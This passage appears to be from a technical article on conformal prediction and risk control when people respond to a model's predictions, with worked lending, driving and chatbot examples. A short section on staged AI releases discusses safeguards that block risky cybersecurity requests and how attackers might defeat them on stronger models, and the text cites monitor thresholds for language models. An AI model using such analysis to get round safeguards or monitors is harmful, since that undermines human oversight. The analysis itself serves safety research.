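Mahrous and Di Pietro ask what a conformal guarantee is worth when retraining has stopped close to a stable point. Suppose that the released model is at a distance ε from the stable one, and that the organisation calibrates it on fresh records collected after its release. Their *transfer theorem* states that its prediction sets, applied to the data that the stable model would produce, have

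coverage ≥ 1 − α − Lε.

The proof starts with fresh calibration, which gives coverage of at least 1 − α on the released model's own data. The distribution of those data is within Lε of the stable model's data distribution in total variation distance, so the paper's general coverage bound limits the loss of coverage to Lε.

L is now the sensitivity in total variation distance, not the Wasserstein sensitivity. Shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 by a small amount changes it by about 0.4 times that amount in total variation, so L is about 0.2 in the example with slope 0.5. If the organisation stops at a prediction of 3.5, half a unit from the stable point, the theorem guarantees at least 90 − 10 = 80 per cent, and the actual figure is 87 per cent.

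### Two populations that no method can tell apart

The same paper proves that no method can guarantee informative coverage at the stable point for every population once L reaches 1. The proof uses a single yes-or-no question and a model that publishes one number θ, the predicted probability of "yes". There are two possible populations, and ε now stands for a very small number:

- In the rising population, the true probability of "yes" is θ + ε, up to a maximum of 1 − ε.
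- In the falling population, it is θ − ε, down to a minimum of ε.

Both populations have an L of 1, because the true probability moves as far as the prediction does. Each round of retraining raises the prediction a little in the rising population, until nearly everyone answers "yes", and lowers it in the falling population, until nearly everyone answers "no". At these stable points, the only informative set that covers 90 per cent of people is "yes" in the rising population and "no" in the falling one.

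For any published prediction, however, the probability of "yes" differs between the populations by at most 2ε. If ε is 0.0001 and the organisation can collect 1,000 records, any method of guessing the population will be wrong at least 27 per cent of the time in one of them, even if the organisation chooses which predictions to publish as it collects the records. With more records, the same argument works for a smaller ε. The safe course is to list both answers, which makes the guarantee vacuous. In simulations with 5,000 records or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro's method almost always listed both.

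The result is about guarantees that hold for every population with sensitivity up to L. An organisation that knew it faced the rising population could safely answer "yes". The target must also hold for each set that a method produces, not just on average across runs. A method that answered "yes" in a random tenth of its runs and listed both answers in the rest would cover 90 per cent on average in either population, but it would have little practical use.

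Accurate probabilities are easier to achieve than informative prediction sets. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that forecasts can match observed frequencies across many groups, however strongly people respond to them. Mahrous and Di Pietro explain that this doesn't contradict their result, because a 50 per cent forecast can be perfectly accurate without ruling out either outcome.

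### The data cost of feedback

When L is below 1, a guarantee at the stable point is possible but takes more data, because feedback enlarges estimation errors. In the opening example, suppose the true mean is 2.1 + 0.5θ instead of 2 + 0.5θ. The two means differ by 0.1 at every published prediction, but their stable points, 4.2 and 4, differ by 0.2. With a slope of 0.9, the stable points are 21 and 20, so the 0.1 difference grows tenfold.

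In general a difference grows by a factor of 1/(1 − L). To keep the final error the same, an organisation must make its estimates more accurate by that factor, and the number of records it needs grows with the square of the accuracy. The cost in data is therefore about

1/(1 − L)²

times the usual amount, leaving out constants and logarithms. This is 4 times at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9, so a lender that would otherwise need 1,000 records would need about 4,000 or 100,000. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no informative method can do better in the worst case. Their own method comes close for smooth, strongly convex losses. It retrains for a number of rounds, averages the models from the later ones to reduce noise, releases the average and calibrates it on fresh records. A second method makes weaker assumptions about the loss, but its data cost can be as high as 1/(1 − L)³, or 1,000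 times at L = 0.9.

Their simulations use the same kind of model as the opening example, with a mean of 0.3 plus a slope times θ. For each slope from 0 to 0.7, they found the smallest sample that kept miscoverage within 2 percentage points of its target. The results roughly followed

records needed = 107/(1 − slope)² + 97.

This gives 204 records with no feedback and 525 at a slope of 0.5. The requirement grows by a factor of about 2.6 rather than 4 because part of it doesn't depend on feedback. Another simulation supported the transfer theorem. When Lε was at most 0.3, coverage depended almost entirely on that product and always stayed above the theorem's limit. Both simulations use the slope as L, although the total variation sensitivity in the theorems is only about 0.4 times the slope here.

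A third test used real credit records from a public competition, with simulated gaming of increasing strength. As gaming grew stronger, the coverage of intervals calibrated on the historical records fell well below the 90 per cent target. Mahrous and Di Pietro's method kept coverage close to the target, but its intervals were much wider when gaming was strong. The baseline had neither retraining nor fresh calibration, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Testing the original model with calibration on fresh records would have shown whether retraining contributed anything to coverage.

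### Can an organisation know its L?

Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L from pilot releases, and reducing the model's influence on decisions if L is 1 or more. But L is the largest response per unit of change between any two models. A pilot that compares a few models can give a lower bound on L, but it can't rule out a stronger response between models it didn't compare.

L is easier to bound in the lending example, where a loan changes the chance of repayment by λ but applicants can't change their scores. L is then at most λB, where B is the highest density of applicants at any score. If λ is 0.1 and 10 of every 1,000 applicants fall within each point of a 100-point scale, B is 0.01 per point and L is at most 0.001. If the same scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, B is 1 and L is at most 0.1.

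L therefore depends on the units in which the lender measures its model, and changing the units can move L above or below 1. The hundred applicants who aimed at slightly wrong thresholds in an earlier example give an L of at least 0.013 per point, or 1.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. The applicants are the same in both cases, so a lender can't conclude from the second figure that an informative guarantee is impossible. The limit of 1 has a clear meaning in the two-population proof because the model and the outcome are both probabilities. Elsewhere, the factor by which retraining shrinks the distance to the stable point is a better guide, because it doesn't depend on the units. For smooth, strongly convex losses, this factor is Lβ/γ.

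Whether L is finite also depends on the choice of distance. For strategic users, Mahrous and Di Pietro state that L is finite if each person's best response varies smoothly with the model. That is enough to limit the Wasserstein distance but not total variation. In the credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, a tiny change in the model shifts every applicant by the same tiny amount, so the Wasserstein distance is tiny too. But if the original records contain only whole numbers, even the smallest shift gives a total variation distance of 1, so no finite L works. Limiting total variation sensitivity requires a further condition, for example that the original features are spread out smoothly, as in a normal distribution. Li and Wai treat the two kinds of sensitivity as separate assumptions and prove results for each.

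### Calibrating the model that users actually face

An organisation that only needs coverage for its released model doesn't have to estimate L. It can keep the model fixed, wait for people to respond, and calibrate on records collected afterwards. Those records and the next user come from the same distribution, so the usual rank argument gives 90 per cent coverage whatever L is. This is the first step of the transfer theorem's proof, and it doesn't require the model to be near a stable point.

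Retraining to a stable point makes the intervals narrower, but coverage doesn't depend on it. If the organisation in the opening example stops at its first prediction of 2, outcomes average 3, and recalibrating gives an interval of about 2.28 on either side of 2. This covers 90 per cent of outcomes but is 39 per cent wider than the interval at the stable point. With a slope of 1.5, retraining never settles, but an interval of 4.28 on either side of a fixed prediction of 2 would still cover 90 per cent of outcomes.

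In the setting of the impossibility result, if the organisation publishes 0.95 as the probability of "yes", about 95 per cent of people answer "yes" in both the rising and the falling population. The single answer "yes" is then informative and meets the 90 per cent target, even if nobody knows which population it is. If the organisation kept retraining in the falling population, with ε at 0.0001, the share answering "yes" would take about 500 rounds to fall to 90 per cent.

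The transfer theorem, by contrast, applies the released model's prediction sets to data that would arise only if the organisation released the stable model instead. That may never happen, and if it did, the organisation could calibrate the stable model directly. The theorem still helps with planning, because it indicates how much coverage might change if the data moved to their stable state.

An organisation often has to release a retrained model before it has any records of how people respond to it. If it calibrates the new model on data from the old one, the general coverage bound implies that coverage falls by at most L times the distance between the two models. In the opening example, the bound guarantees at least 80 per cent coverage after a move from 3 to 3.5, until fresh records arrive. The table shows that the actual coverage is 89 per cent.

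### When users react to the threshold

Fresh calibration also requires that people respond to the model and not to the threshold that calibration produces. The lender's rule violates this requirement because the threshold determines who gets a loan.

In the earlier example with whole-number scores, raising the threshold from 60 to 61 only reduced the failure rate from 7.9 to 7.6 per cent, because applicants then aimed for 62. Suppose the lender recalibrates after every round and somehow also learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Each round's records contain many defaulters just above the threshold, so the lender raises it by another point, and applicants raise their scores to match if they need no more than 10 extra points. When the threshold reaches 70, nobody who started at 60 or below can pass, and the failure rate is 4.9 per cent. But the new records contain no defaulters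 between 61 and 70, so recalibration lowers the threshold to 60 and the cycle starts again. The failure rate exceeds 5 per cent in ten of every eleven rounds.

Each calibration is correct for the threshold that produced its data. The lender could end the cycle by leaving the threshold at 70 and confirming the failure rate there on new records.

The same circular dependence arises in robotics when a calibrated safety margin determines how a robot moves. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the controller that collected the calibration data was always safe, but a controller that uses the resulting margin can become unsafe. The robot must stay on the positive side of a boundary, but its internal model has the effect of its controls backwards. The original controller happened to push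 the robot away from the boundary. The new controller adds a margin for error by pushing harder in the direction that is safe according to the model. That direction is actually toward the boundary, so the controller can drive the robot across it.

### Recalibrating in rounds

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, propose a method for the case where others react to the calibrated margin. A simulated vehicle predicts where the vehicles around it will go and keeps a safety distance based on its past prediction errors. When it gives the others more room, they drive differently, and the old errors no longer represent the new ones. The method therefore repeats four steps:

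1. It runs the vehicle with the current safety distances and records 250 trips.
2. It calibrates new distances on the prediction errors from those trips.
3. It moves 80 or 90 per cent of the way from the old distances to the new ones, to prevent large swings.
4. It stops when the distances change by less than a set amount.

The theorem assumes a limit on how much driving behaviour shifts per unit change in the safety distance, and another on how much the calibrated distance changes per unit shift in driving behaviour. If the product of the two limits is below 1, the rounds converge. The condition again ensures that a change shrinks each time it goes round the loop.

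Binny and Dixit argue that under mild assumptions the second limit is at most 1, but a calibrated distance can jump when the errors barely change. Suppose 90.05 per cent of prediction errors are 1 metre and the rest are 5 metres. If 0.1 per cent of all the errors change from 1 metre to 5, the average movement is only 4 millimetres, but the 90th percentile jumps by 4 metres. That is 1,000 times as far, so the limit would have to be at least 1,000.

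The tests used either two vehicles, only one of which used safety distances, or three vehicles that all did. A prediction counted as a miss if its error exceeded the calibrated distance, and a trip counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Method | Misses, two vehicles (target 15%) | Success, two vehicles | Misses, three vehicles (target 10%) | Success, three vehicles |
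|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for prediction error | – | 57.0% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated in rounds | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, with predictor retrained | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, a single calibration gave distances that were far too large, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three vehicles, the distances were too small four times as often as they should have been.

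The paper reports an improvement in success rate of up to 9.6 per cent. This matches the relative increase with three vehicles, where the rate rose 8.5 percentage points, from 88.5 to 97.0 per cent. That gain required retraining the predictor as well as recalibrating. Recalibration alone brought the miss rate close to its target but barely changed the success rate.

The results with three vehicles also cast doubt on convergence. When Binny and Dixit kept recalibrating without retraining after meeting the stopping rule, the distances began to swing again. They conclude that the stable point is unstable in this case. A rule that stops the process when the change between two rounds is small can therefore stop it before it has settled.

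### Users who have not finished responding

All of these methods require people to finish responding before the organisation collects its calibration data. If people respond slowly, fresh records can be out of date by the time the organisation uses them. Suppose that in the opening example the organisation keeps its prediction at 2, and the average outcome moves from 2 towards 3, closing 30 per cent of the remaining gap each month. An interval calibrated on outcomes one month after release has a half-width of about 1.72 and covers 90 per cent of them. As people continue to respond, the same interval's coverage falls to 76 per cent.

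Waiting may be impractical when outcomes take a long time to appear. The schedule in Mahrous and Di Pietro's proof has 35 rounds if there are 100,000 records in total and the distance halves each round. A lender that waits a year for repayments in each round would finish after 35 years. If the distance shrank by only a tenth per round, the schedule would have 221 rounds.

People who use the system in the early rounds also bear more of its errors. If 1,000 people arrive in each round of the opening example, the intervals fail for about 220 more people in total than a 10 per cent rate would allow, and about three quarters of those extra failures occur in the first round. Among the three vehicles with retrained predictors, the miss rate was 71 per cent in the first round of calibrated driving, 27 per cent in the second and 12 per cent in the third, and it met the 10 per cent target only in the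 fourth. A guarantee that holds once everyone has settled doesn't protect these early users. An organisation could do that only by starting with a cautious setting.

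## Loosening a safe setting step by step

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start with a setting so cautious that it cannot fail. They observe how people behave under it, then loosen it in steps small enough to keep every intermediate setting safe. Their method extends *risk control*, which chooses a threshold on the assumption that people won't change their behavior in response to it.

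### Choosing a threshold by its upper bound

Coverage treats every miss as equally bad, but some mistakes cost more than others. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give the example of a brain scan, where leaving a stroke off the list of possible diagnoses might count as a loss of 100 and leaving off "normal" as 0.1. Risk control limits the average loss:

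1. The organisation orders its possible settings from strictest to loosest, so that loosening never reduces the loss on any case.
2. For each setting, it uses held-out records to compute an upper confidence bound on the average loss.
3. It picks the loosest setting for which this bound, and the bound for every stricter setting, is below the target α.

The chosen setting's average loss is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The lender can search all 101 thresholds this way without dividing δ among them. Suppose the true loss equals α at a threshold of 64. The lender can choose a looser threshold only if the bound at 64 is also below α, which would put it below the true loss. The chance of that error is at most δ.

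For the lender's 5 per cent target and 95 per cent confidence, the exact binomial bound allows at most 38 failures among the 1,000 calibration records. The threshold is then the 962nd smallest number instead of the 951st. This threshold is stricter, but the guarantee applies to the specific threshold the lender has chosen rather than to an average over calibration sets.

Bates and colleagues still require the calibration records and future cases to come from the same distribution. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which uses risk control to set thresholds for monitors of language models, has the same requirement.

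### Allowing for the next response

In Li and colleagues' main example, a lender automatically accepts every applicant whose predicted risk is at or below a cutoff and sends everyone else to human review. Predicted risk runs from 0 to 1, and raising the cutoff loosens the rule. The loss is 1 if the lender automatically accepts someone who later falls seriously behind on payments, and 0 otherwise. The lender starts by sending everyone to review, which makes the loss zero.

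In each round, the lender collects records under the current cutoff. It then raises the cutoff as far as it can while keeping

observed loss + sampling margin + τ × (size of the step) ≤ α.

The observed loss is what the *new* cutoff would have produced on the current records. The margin allows for an unlucky sample. The lender has not yet seen how applicants will respond to the new cutoff, so the last term allows for that response.

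Suppose α is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and the lender collects 2,000 records per round. If it allows for up to 100 rounds, each round gets a hundredth of δ, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.044. With τ at 1.38, the first step can be at most

(0.3 − 0.044) / 1.38 ≈ 0.19,

even if the observed loss is zero. The lender could at first accept only applicants with a predicted risk of up to 0.19, however good its records looked.

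The proof splits the loss at the new cutoff into two parts. The first is the loss the new cutoff would cause if applicants still behaved as they did under the old one. Unless the sample is unusually misleading, this is at most the observed loss plus the margin. The second is the change in loss when applicants respond to the new cutoff, which is at most the sensitivity L times the size of the step. So if τ is at least L, the sum of the two parts is at most α. The same argument applies to every later step, and the chances of a misleading sample add up to at most δ over all the rounds.

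L here measures the Wasserstein distance between distributions of losses, not of full records, so changes that affect no loss don't count.

The guarantee covers the whole sequence of cutoffs at once. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026), by contrast, measures risk separately at each checkpoint, with a nominal confidence of 80 per cent in its experiments. With five such checkpoints, each guarantee could fail in a different fifth of runs, so that no run would be safe at every checkpoint.

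The procedure stops when the next step would be no larger than a fixed minimum. If the minimum is 0.01, there can be at most 100 rounds, because the cutoff cannot rise above 1. Li and colleagues also prove that the final setting is not much stricter than necessary. Its loss is at least

α − 2 × margin − 2τ × (minimum step),

which is about 0.185 in this example. If no minimum step fits the lender's data and its desired precision, the procedure returns the starting setting, and the guarantee is vacuous.

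### Too much caution and too little

An invented example shows the effect of τ. Suppose that raising the cutoff by 0.1 immediately lets in delinquent borrowers equal to 3 per cent of all applicants, and another 3 per cent once applicants have responded. The true sensitivity is then 0.3. The table uses α = 0.3 and a margin of 0.044, leaves out random variation, and shows each loss after applicants have responded.

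| τ | Cutoff after 1 round | Loss | Cutoff after 5 rounds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1.38 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

A lender that knew the sensitivity exactly could get there in one step. Overestimating it makes the steps smaller than necessary, so the procedure takes longer. Underestimating it leads to a loss above α in the first round, which the procedure can't undo because its update rule can only loosen the cutoff or leave it unchanged. It would therefore return 0.64 even though the second round's records show a loss of 0.38. A lender should add a rule for tightening the cutoff, although this would protect only later applicants.

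The extra term also prevents the cycle that the lender went through when it recalibrated after every round. At a threshold of 70, the failure rate was 4.9 per cent, and the lender's records made a threshold of 60 look just as safe. But each point by which the lender lowers the threshold lets another 10 applicants per 1,000 reach it by gaming, and 3 of those default. With τ at 0.003 per point, the allowance for a ten-point step is 3 percentage points. Adding this to the 4.9 per cent gives 7.9 per cent, exactly the failure rate that gaming produced at 60, so the lender would not lower the threshold to 60.

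Strictly, this lender violates the assumption in Li and colleagues, because applicants pile up exactly at the threshold. Even a tiny change in the threshold moves the pile, so a cutoff between its old and new positions would have very different losses before and after the change. But the safety proof compares the two groups of applicants only at the new, looser threshold, which everyone in the old pile already passes. For perfectly calculating applicants, a lender could therefore use a weaker condition that limits the difference in losses only at the new threshold.

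### The credit experiment

Li and colleagues tested the method on credit records from a public competition, with simulated responses. Applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that would bring them to or below the cutoff, even if a smaller drop would have been enough. Risk could not fall below zero. The target α was 0.3, δ was 0.1, and each round used 2,000 records. The final loss was supposed to lie between 0.218 and 0.3.

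Hoeffding's margin of 0.044 was too wide for this, since twice the margin exceeds the permitted range of 0.082. The experiment used a narrower margin based on the central limit theorem. That margin is a large-sample approximation, so it does not strictly guarantee the stated confidence at 2,000 records.

The researchers calculated that the sensitivity was at most 1.38. In their simulation, this bound is the share of applicants who become seriously delinquent (0.432) times the highest density of those applicants at any predicted risk (3.20). They then ran the procedure 1,000 times with different splits of the data into calibration and validation records.

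With τ at 1 or 2, almost no runs ended outside the intended range. The final loss also stayed within 0.3 at τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.8, although both values are well below 1.38, the upper limit on the sensitivity. The share of failed runs rose above 10 per cent as τ fell from 0.5 to 0.2. Li and colleagues suggest that the true sensitivity may lie between those two values, since the upper limit has to hold at every cutoff. Larger values of τ made the procedure slower, as expected.

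These results support the proof but are little help to a lender choosing τ. All 1,000 runs used the same dataset and the same rule for applicants' behaviour, and the researchers used that rule to calculate the limit of 1.38. The target was also lenient. The researchers resampled the data to include far more delinquent borrowers than the original records, and even automatically accepting everyone would have given a loss of only about 0.43. For a lender with a 5 per cent target, a margin of 4.4 percentage points would leave almost no room for the first step.

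### Limiting the worst losses

The average loss can be low even when a few losses are very large, so Li and colleagues also control the average loss among the worst 10 per cent of cases. If a change in losses falls entirely on those cases, their average moves ten times as far as the overall average, so τ must be at least ten times the sensitivity.

This test kept the original mix of borrowers, of whom 6.4 per cent became seriously delinquent, and gave each delinquency a random cost between 0 and 1. The sensitivity was at most 0.205, so τ had to be at least 2.05. The target was 0.25, compared with about 0.32 if the lender accepted everyone. Each round needed 10,000 records instead of 2,000, because at least 93.6 per cent had no loss and gave little information about where to set the cutoff.

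The runs ended within the intended range, from 0.13 to 0.25, and the researchers describe their margins as somewhat generous. The margin also requires the lender to know the overall delinquency rate. If approval makes people more likely to fall behind, a rate taken from old records could be too low.

### What the lender has to know first

The starting setting must be safe, and people must be willing to use the system under it. Sending every application to human review meets both conditions, since the lender can keep making loans. A chatbot that refuses every question also has zero loss, but few people would keep using it, and those who did might differ from the people who arrive once it starts answering. The allowance for the first step would have to cover this change in users. An organisation could instead start from any setting whose loss it already knows to be below α, because the proof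 doesn't need the initial loss to be zero.

The lender also needs outcomes for people the current cutoff does not accept, since a looser cutoff would accept some of them. The competition data included an outcome for everyone, but a real lender has none for the applicants its reviewers refuse. If it left these applicants out, it would usually underestimate its loss. It could avoid this by lending to a random sample of the applicants it is considering accepting next, though some additional loans would default. It would also have to wait for repayments in each round.

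Each round's records must reflect the full response to the current cutoff. Suppose a step will eventually raise the loss by 10 percentage points, but only 3 have appeared when the lender collects its records. The lender would treat the missing 7 points as room for another step. The allowance doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the response to the next step, not the rest of the response to earlier ones. Several steps taken too quickly could push the loss well above α, even if τ is larger than the sensitivity.

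Choosing τ is the hardest part. Li and colleagues say that the sensitivity is usually unknown and suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the field. A trial like the Kenyan phone experiment could help, although, like any pilot, it gives only a lower limit on the sensitivity. The lender can at least check its choice after each step. For example, after a step of 0.1, the loss might be 0.14 when the old records predicted 0.08 for the same cutoff. Apart from sampling error and drift, the extra 0.06 means a response of 0.6 per unit of cutoff, so a τ of 0.5 would be too low. The lender can catch such a mistake in the early steps, while the loss is still far below α, but those steps do not show how people will respond to later ones.

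### Staged release of AI systems

AI developers also release systems in stages and use what they learn at one stage to plan the next. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to a small group of partners. It then released a less capable model to the public, with safeguards that block high-risk cybersecurity requests. In the release announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic says that what it learns from real use of these safeguards will help it work towards a broad release of models like Mythos. At the US government's request, OpenAI similarly began with a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models for trusted partners, and it planned to continue testing before a wider release.

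This resembles the first steps of Performative Risk Control. Withholding a model from the public prevents public misuse, and each wider release produces evidence that laboratory tests can't. But the rule for taking the next step is much less definite. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* makes general access depend on "highly robust safeguards", which the company said that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. That condition has no counterpart to α, the sampling margin or τ, so an outsider can't calculate whether the evidence from one stage justifies the next.

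Evidence from one stage is also harder to apply to the next. The lender changes one cutoff and observes the same population of applicants in every round. In Anthropic's case, both the model and its users changed between stages. Trusted partners have little reason to attack the safeguards, and members of the public gain less by defeating them on a weaker model than on a stronger one. If people weigh the effort of an attack against its reward, safeguards that withstood attacks on the weaker model could fail on the stronger one. Developers may not notice such failures, because successful misuse leaves a less clear record than a missed loan payment.

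A developer could bring its release closer to the method by keeping the model the same and widening access to randomly chosen members of the public. It would have to state in advance the rate of harmful answers it will accept, and check a sample of the answers its safeguards did not block. Even then, the rate could rise as access widened, because a larger group of users might share attacks more quickly.

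Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. The model's safeguards rerouted risky requests to a weaker model, which gave the company a setting between refusing a request and answering it with full capability. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Like the stopping rule in Performative Risk Control, a pause on new releases prevents further loosening but does not tighten the settings people already use.

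## Reweighting old data and correcting errors as they arrive

Performative Risk Control requires a limit on how strongly people will respond to the next setting. An organisation without such a limit can instead reweight its old records to resemble the people who now use its system, but this requires probabilities it may not know. Another option is to adjust its threshold after every error, whatever the cause, but the organisation may never see the outcomes it needs to do this.

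### Weighting old records to match new applicants

Suppose the lender's 1,000 calibration records include 200 first-time borrowers, but after release first-time borrowers make up half of all applicants. The lender can correct for this by giving each old record the weight

w(x) = share of new applicants with features x / share of old applicants with features x.

A first-time borrower's record gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and every other record gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The table shows the failures at the lender's old threshold and at a stricter one.

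| Group | Old records | Weight | Failures, old threshold | Weighted | Failures, stricter threshold | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time borrowers | 200 | 2.5 | 34 | 85 | 16 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 0.625 | 16 | 10 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 50 | 95 | 28 | 47.5 |

The old threshold appears to have a failure rate of 5 per cent before weighting. Weighting the data raises the estimate to 9.5 per cent, the rate the lender would see with its new applicants. The stricter threshold lowers that rate to 4.75 per cent.

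Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proved in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) that such weights restore the conformal guarantee. Their proof makes each case's chance of being the new one proportional to its weight, whereas the ordinary proof treats all cases as equally likely. The lender also counts the new applicant's weight as a failure, because her outcome is unknown. For a first-time borrower at the stricter threshold, the weighted share of failures is (47.5 + 2.5)/1,002.5, or just under 5 per cent.

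The guarantee is still an average. At the stricter threshold, 8 per cent of first-time borrowers fail and 1.5 per cent of everyone else.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, which they resampled to create a known shift. Ordinary prediction intervals with a 90 per cent target covered 82.2 per cent of the shifted cases, and weighted intervals covered 90.8 per cent. Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weights, because a few heavily weighted records then determine most of the result. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of records is

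(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the lender, this gives 640 instead of 1,000. If first-time borrowers grew to 90 per cent of applicants, the figure would fall to about 246.

The lender can estimate the weights from new applications alone, without waiting for repayments. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite several results that give approximate coverage when the weights are only approximately right. But the method also requires that applicants with the same features carry the same risk as before, and gaming changes that risk. When a hundred refused applicants cleared their cards with borrowed money, the number scoring above the threshold rose from 600 to 700 per 1,000. Weighting the old records to match would raise the estimated number of defaults from 49 to about 57 (49 × 700/600), but the true number was 79. The estimate is too low because it applies the 8 per cent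 default rate of people who already scored above the threshold to the newcomers, 30 per cent of whom defaulted.

A lender that cannot estimate the weights could choose them in advance, for example by giving recent records more weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* allows this even when the changes in risk are unknown, as long as they are small.

### When the system chooses its own next inputs

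In one setting, an organisation knows the weights exactly. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, consider an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to propose a new protein with a higher predicted quality. The new protein comes from a different distribution, which depends on the training data. The paper calls this *feedback covariate shift*. The weights are known because the engineer's own algorithm sets the probability of proposing each protein, and the model can't change the quality of any given protein.

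Ordinary weights assume that the new case is independent of the old ones, but here the algorithm might have favoured different proposals if one training protein had been different. Fannjiang and colleagues therefore calculate, for each training protein, how likely the algorithm would have been to propose it after training on all the others and the new one. Their introduction lists strategic classification among the settings with feedback loops, but their main examples of feedback covariate shift are systems that select inputs or take actions themselves.

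*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to feedback over many rounds. It weights each ordering of the data by its actual probability instead of treating all orderings as equally likely. Suppose two proteins, A and B, were equally likely to come first. If the system proposes B after A with probability 0.6, and A after B with probability 0.2, then the probability that B came last is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under exchangeability. The probability of each protein's measured quality appears in every ordering and cancels out, which leaves only the proposal probabilities.

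In theory this works for any data distribution with a density. But it requires knowing that distribution and considering every ordering of the data, and just 20 cases have more than two billion billion orderings. Prinster and colleagues make the calculation manageable by considering only the most recent rounds. In simulated protein design with a neural network, versions that accounted for the last three or four rounds kept coverage at the target for all ten rounds, while ordinary conformal prediction and the single-round method fell below it. Some of the intervals were infinitely wide, but limiting how strongly the system could favour some proteins over others kept them finite.

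### Limiting a new policy with data from a safe one

The same idea can determine how far a system may depart from behaviour known to be safe. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a safe *policy* (a rule that gives each possible action a probability) and a new policy that performs better but may be unsafe. They cap the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. As β increases, the result shifts from the safe policy to the new one.

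For example, suppose a medical chatbot can give detailed or brief answers. The safe policy gives detailed answers 10 per cent of the time and the new one 80 per cent. False claims appear in 20 per cent of detailed answers and 1 per cent of brief ones, so the error rate is 2.9 per cent under the safe policy and 16.2 per cent under the new one. With β at 0.5, detailed answers are capped at 0.05, while brief answers stay at 0.2. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 makes 20 per cent of answers detailed. The operator can estimate the error rate of this policy without deploying it by weighting each old detailed answer by 0.2/0.1 and each old brief answer by 0.8/0.9, which gives 4.8 per cent. With β at 1, the estimate would be 7.3 per cent.

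The method tries values of β from the most cautious upwards and stops before the estimate, plus an allowance for the next case, exceeds the target. The expected loss is then at most the target plus a term that depends on how much the chosen β would change if one record were replaced. In a simulated sequence-design task, more than 80 per cent of the uncontrolled system's proposals soon violated the task's constraints, while violations under the capped policies stayed near the chosen levels.

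The operator knows how its chatbot chooses between answers, but not which questions people will ask. If users notice the more detailed answers and start asking harder questions, false claims might appear in 35 per cent of detailed answers instead of 20. The error rate with β at 0.5 would then be 7.8 per cent. Prinster and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on a stable distribution of contexts (here, users' questions) and that a shift may require recalibration.

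*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* replaces the guarantee on expected loss with one that holds with a chosen probability for the selected policy. The method estimates the furthest the calculated risk might fall below the true risk for any candidate policy, and uses that error as a safety margin. If no candidate passes, the system falls back on a policy already known to be safe. The proof assumes a finite list of candidates and i.i.d. contexts, and its stated probability is exact only in the limit of many rounds. The experiment with a language model used a sequence of models fixed in advance, so neither the models nor the questions depended on earlier results.

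### Correcting the error level after every case

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about where the data come from. Their method builds each prediction set with a working error level, α(t), and updates it once the true answer is known:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t)).

Here α is the target error rate, error(t) is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 10 per cent target and γ = 0.005, the value used in the experiments, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045 and makes later sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

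The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates:

1. After T rounds, α(T+1) = α(1) + γ × (αT − number of errors).
2. Rearranging gives average error − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).
3. If the working level falls below 0, the set contains every answer and can't miss, so the level rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
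4. The average error thus differs from α by at most (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

With α(1) at 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the limit is 0.905/50, or about 1.8 percentage points. The limit on excess errors is tighter because the working level can't fall below −0.005, so the average error can exceed the target by at most 0.105/50, or about 0.2 points. After 1,000 rounds, the two limits are 18 and 2.1 points.

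This argument doesn't depend on how the data are distributed, so the result would hold even if users who knew the working level chose every case to cause errors. It would also hold whether users responded to the model or to the threshold, a distinction that made recalibration in rounds fail.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and showed four on which a fixed error level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On all 12, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year periods stayed close to 90 per cent. The stock prices were not responding to the prediction sets, so the experiment tests the method against drift, and only the proof covers adaptation to the predictions.

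### What a correct average can hide

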